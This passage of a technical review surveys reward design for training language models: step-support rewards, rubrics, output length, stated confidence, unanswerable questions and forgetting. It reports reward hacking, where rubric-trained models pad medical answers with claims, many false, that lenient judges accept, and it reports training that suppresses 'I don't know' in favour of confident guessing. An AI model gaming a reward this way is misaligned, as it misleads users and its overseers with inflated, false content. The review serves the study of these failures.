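For training, they added the share of supported steps to a reward for the answer. With $K$ steps, and $s_k$ equal to 1 if step $k$ is supported and 0 if not,

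$$r=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k.$$

The format part of the reward is 0 for the right layout and −1 otherwise, and the answer part measures word overlap with the correct answer. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on traces labelled by three larger language models, classifies each step as supported or unsupported.

The table compares this reward with and without its last part. The answer scores are for questions that need facts from several passages. Two language models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, judged the steps.

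| Model and reward | Answer score (F1, %) | Supported steps, Qwen (%) | Supported steps, Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B, answer | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, answer and steps | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 8B, untrained | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, answer | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, answer and steps | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, both models gave better answers but wrote fewer supported steps. Adding the step reward reversed that decline and raised the answer score a little further. A 4-billion-parameter model benefited in the same way from the step reward, although the answer reward alone had not lowered its share of supported steps. The 8-billion-parameter model ended only 1 or 2 points above where it started, so the step reward mostly prevented a decline.

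This is the most informative comparison among these studies, because it includes a model trained without the explanation reward and scores the explanations of both models. But the scoring isn't independent of the training. The Qwen judge was one of the three models that labelled the reward model's training data, and another of the three came from the Gemma family. If these judges miss the same kinds of error, the reward model will have learned to miss them too, and we couldn't tell from the final scores. Pham and colleagues had human labels for testing the judges, but no people scored the trained models' steps.

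As with the Knowledge Index, a model could also raise this share by padding, for example with sentences copied from the source.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists separate criteria for judging an explanation, each worth a number of points. An LLM judge decides which criteria an output meets, and the points for those criteria add up to the reward. Specialists can write the rubrics, but each question may need its own, so developers often have a model write them. Cai and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which a strong language model writes the rubrics in advance.

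A rubric for the thiamine question might look like this one, written here as an illustration.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives thiamine as the answer | 5 |
| Identifies Wernicke's encephalopathy | 2 |
| Bases this on his confusion, unsteadiness and eye movements | 2 |
| Explains that alcohol dependence can lead to a lack of thiamine | 1 |
| Makes a false medical claim in the explanation | −3 |

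Suppose the three outputs from the earlier example are in a group with a fourth that scores 0. The first identifies Wernicke's encephalopathy from the man's signs and answers thiamine, so it scores 9. The second also answers thiamine but makes the false claim about alcohol, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2. The third makes the right diagnosis from his signs but answers vitamin B12, so it scores 4. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from the plain correctness and format reward.

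| Output | Correctness and format | Rubric | Rubric, if the judge misses the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound explanation, thiamine | +0.96 | +1.57 | +1.41 |
| False explanation, thiamine | +0.96 | −0.52 | +0.16 |
| Right diagnosis, vitamin B12 | −0.58 | +0.07 | −0.16 |
| Neither | −1.35 | −1.12 | −1.41 |

Unlike the plain reward, the rubric gives different scores to the two outputs that answer thiamine, so training now makes the false explanation less likely. But if the judge misses the one false sentence, that explanation gets a positive advantage again. This is a real risk, since the judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested hardly reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution.

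The rubric also makes the vitamin B12 output slightly more likely, because its 4 points for a good diagnosis put it just above the group average. A developer who considers this unacceptable can add a correctness gate, which reduces the B12 output's score to 0 and its advantage to −0.74. However, the model then gets no credit for a correct diagnosis that leads to the wrong vitamin.

With or without a gate, most criteria in a rubric like this one give points for including something. A model can therefore raise its score by writing more and mentioning every point a judge might look for. Each extra sentence could add a false claim, and a few deductions may not stop false claims from becoming more common during training.

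## Changes in length, confidence and invented claims

In one experiment, a rubric reward did make false claims more common. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, trained models on medical and science questions that each came with a rubric. One question asks which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 (thiamine) causes. The answer is beriberi, but the rubric has 23 criteria, and a model that only names the disease misses most of the points. Some of the criteria worth the most points require at least four symptoms of each type of beriberi, a risk factor other than poor diet or alcoholism, and a warning to seek medical help immediately.

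### More claims, and more false ones

Rezaei and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then audited the trained model's answers to 300 questions from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-5.4 listed every checkable claim in each answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or fabricated, using its own knowledge and no web search. In the table, which compares GRPO with the team's own method, self-distillation, false claims are those labelled incorrect or fabricated.

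| Training steps | Claims per answer, GRPO | False, GRPO (%) | Claims per answer, self-distillation | False, self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | 30.5 | 16.1 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 29.2 | 40.1 | 25.6 | 34.5 |
| 300 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 24.8 | 35.6 |
| 450 | 38.4 | 45.1 | 25.8 | 35.1 |

After GRPO, the average answer contained about 21 true claims, up from 11, and 17 false ones, up from 5, so more than half of the added claims were false.

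In the audit, GPT-5.4 also counted a claim as incorrect if it was oversimplified or lacked an important caveat, so the share of false claims includes more than made-up facts. Rezaei and colleagues treat the audit as supporting evidence because a language model did all of it. The gap between the two methods is more reliable than the percentages, since the same model audited both.

In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the original model is given both the question and the rubric. The model being trained is given only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the frozen copy's. No judge scores the answer, so adding claims that the copy would not have made earns no reward. Across four models, self-distillation raised rubric scores on medical tests by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO. The share of false claims still rose by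 almost 5 points with self-distillation.

The rubric scores did not reflect the false claims. On HealthBench's own rubrics, the GRPO model scored 32.9% at its best checkpoint, up from 23.5% before training and above the self-distilled model's 30.1%.

Using a more accurate judge helps only in part. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion or was only on the right topic.

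The rubrics were the other problem. When the three stronger models used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the better judge on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed gave 90.2% of their weight to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out.

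A plain correctness reward gives no points for extra claims, and in the fertility study, specialists flagged slightly fewer outputs for hallucination after GRPO.

### Why outputs get longer or shorter

An output ends when the model draws a special end token. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a long correct output reinforces many decisions to keep writing, and a long wrong one discourages many. Suppose that a share $s$ of the $G$ outputs in a group are correct, the reward is 1 or 0, and all tokens count equally. The net push towards longer outputs is then

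$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,|y_i| = G\sqrt{s(1-s)}\,\big(L_{\text{correct}}-L_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{correct}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong outputs. *Cliff* (2026) reaches the same conclusion: GRPO lengthens outputs when, and only when, the correct ones are longer. This is likely in competition mathematics, where extra working often helps. On a question that the model can answer from memory, the longer outputs may be the ones in which it got lost.

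Other parts of the set-up also affect length.

- **Difficulty.** GRPO's division by length favours short correct outputs and long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the balance depends on accuracy, so easy training questions push towards short outputs and hard ones towards long outputs. It considers this effect small in GRPO and larger in a related algorithm, GSPO.
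- **Data filtering.** According to *NGRPO* (2025), DAPO's outputs are longer during training because it discards questions that the model always gets right, which leaves the harder ones. On test questions, outputs from DAPO, GRPO and PPO all became steadily shorter.
- **Length limits.** An output that runs out of space before it reaches an answer usually earns nothing. *CodeReasoner* (2025) gives this as the reason why its model's traces became shorter while the reward rose. Some developers also subtract points for length, as *DLER* (2025) describes.

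*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained with plain GRPO learned to answer questions about sound recordings with very short outputs and hardly any reasoning. With the paper's own reward but no length penalty, the outputs grew out of control. The same reward can also affect length differently in different models. Rezaei and colleagues found that GRPO with a rubric judge made Qwen2.5's answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as self-distillation did. On science questions, however, it shortened the outputs of Qwen3 models, which already wrote long traces before training.

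Length alone is therefore a poor measure of quality. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a method that discouraged long outputs was often more accurate than GRPO. But very short outputs can also hurt performance. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a MiniCPM model several times with the same GRPO recipe and different random seeds, and the average output ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. Outputs from the paper's own method averaged 3,275 tokens, and its two largest gains were over the two GRPO runs with the shortest outputs. Part of its advantage may come from length, but testing this would require a comparison at equal length. Similar differences in length could distort other comparisons between training methods, as could cut-off outputs like those in Chaudhry's counting experiment.

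### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other output earns 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing earns more on average whenever it has any chance of being right. Format rewards don't change this, because both outputs can follow the required format.

When wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn 0, GRPO trains the model against admitting ignorance. If three outputs in a group are "I don't know" and the fourth is a lucky guess, the guess has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If the guess is wrong, all four outputs earn 0, so the rewards don't change the model. The rewards can therefore only make "I don't know" less likely.

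A penalty for wrong answers removes this problem. In a scheme that *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes, a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. Answering then pays only if

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With $\lambda=3$, it should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar reward, along with the usual format tags, on medical exam questions and made the points for "I don't know" adjustable.

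The penalty can also lead a model to decline every time. All its outputs then earn the same reward, so GRPO has no signal for teaching it to answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and notes that several other teams have run into an "abstention trap".

### Stated confidence

A model can also answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a squared-error term to the correctness reward, the same rule that ReFIne later used. If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

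$$R=r-(q-r)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$, the average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence would fail here. With a logarithmic rule, a model that is 50% sure and says so would get an average reward of −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

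Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and six other tests. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

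| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests (%) | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the calibration error almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tests. A model that expressed certainty in nearly every answer would have the same error. Training reduced the error on HotpotQA only because the model was right more often. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, the error grew.

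The correctness-only model was not trained to state its confidence, so it is a weak baseline. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether that model's answers were right, reached errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests. The new reward did slightly better and did not require a second model.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found the same overconfidence in the newer model Qwen3-8B. During GRPO on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also tested the reward from Damani and colleagues. The figures below come from models that had to state their confidence.

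| Training | Accuracy, five tests (%) | Calibration error, five tests | Accuracy, 2024 AIME (%) | Calibration error, 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0.44 | 25.8 | 0.53 |
| GRPO, correctness | 57.4 | 0.37 | 40.0 | 0.52 |
| GRPO, correctness and confidence | 56.5 | 0.14 | 32.8 | 0.22 |
| Separate advantages | 60.8 | 0.13 | 41.6 | 0.19 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the combined reward reduces accuracy, and they prove that the updates for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. This is compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best final behaviour and not how training reaches it. But the measured loss of accuracy averages less than 1 point over five tests. Training with the combined reward gave higher accuracy than plain GRPO on the three easier tests and lower accuracy on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems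 each.

Their remedy, in the last row, gives the reasoning and answer tokens an advantage based on correctness. The tokens that state the confidence get a separate advantage, based on how close the stated confidence is to a mix of this answer's correctness and the share of the group's answers that were correct.

The algorithm itself can add to overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards exaggerates the advantage of extreme probabilities, even when the reward favours calibrated ones. Without that division, the bias nearly disappears.

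### Questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models still recognise unanswerable questions after this kind of training. They trained four models on competition mathematics with PPO and a correctness reward. Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell for all four, in some cases by more than 80%, even though every training question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

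They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The model earned the point on these problems only by answering "I don't know". In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary training and the second is for training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refused, unanswerable maths (%) | Refused, unanswerable factual questions (%) | Accuracy, school arithmetic (%) |
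|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The three larger models learned to refuse in mathematics, and this carried over to factual questions. The smallest model hardly changed. Accuracy on a set of 40 competition problems fell by 3 to 10 points, a larger drop than in school arithmetic. Faulty training examples may explain some of this drop, since in a manual check about 13% of o3-mini's problems were not properly unanswerable.

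The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so the 99% refusal rate could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. Testing the model on ordinary factual questions as well would show whether it does. For answerable questions, the reward still scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so it trains a model to spot defective questions but doesn't encourage it to admit when it can't solve a sound one.

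### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the new task, such as following instructions or writing code. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered general capability scores by an average of 33.2 points.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the SFT models had lost more of their earlier skills than the GRPO models, which had kept nearly all of theirs.

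Their explanation is the distance from the original model, measured as the average KL divergence on questions from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. A task usually has many good solutions. Reinforcement learning reinforces outputs that the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close by. SFT pulls the model towards whatever text the dataset contains, however unlike the model's own writing.

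They tested this on a small network that had to label images of digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. When they used SFT to train the small network on the correct labels closest to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong outputs behaved much like GRPO, so the protection against forgetting seems to come from training on the model's own fresh outputs and not from penalising mistakes.

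*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT, in most cases even without a KL penalty. SFT on the model's own correct outputs also caused much less forgetting if the team generated new outputs before each pass through the data.

The distance explanation has exceptions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that after training on biomedical questions, models with a larger KL divergence often kept more of their ability to follow instructions, though it had only six data points for each model and task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model: SFT also fits the style of its examples, which can disturb earlier predictions even if every example is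 correct.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, where they argue that much of the forgetting comes from the settings used for SFT. They used two sets of SFT settings to train Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on earlier skills. They also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, with Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing.

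Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that SFT then learned too little. Smaller batches may explain the difference, because they allow more updates in the same number of passes through the data. Most of the new comparisons are between SFT and a self-distillation method, not GRPO, so they don't show that SFT always retains as much as GRPO. Self-distillation forgot less across a wider range of settings, but it could also lose earlier skills when Joshi and colleagues chose its settings only by performance on the new task. With any method, they recommend testing a small sample of earlier skills while choosing the settings.
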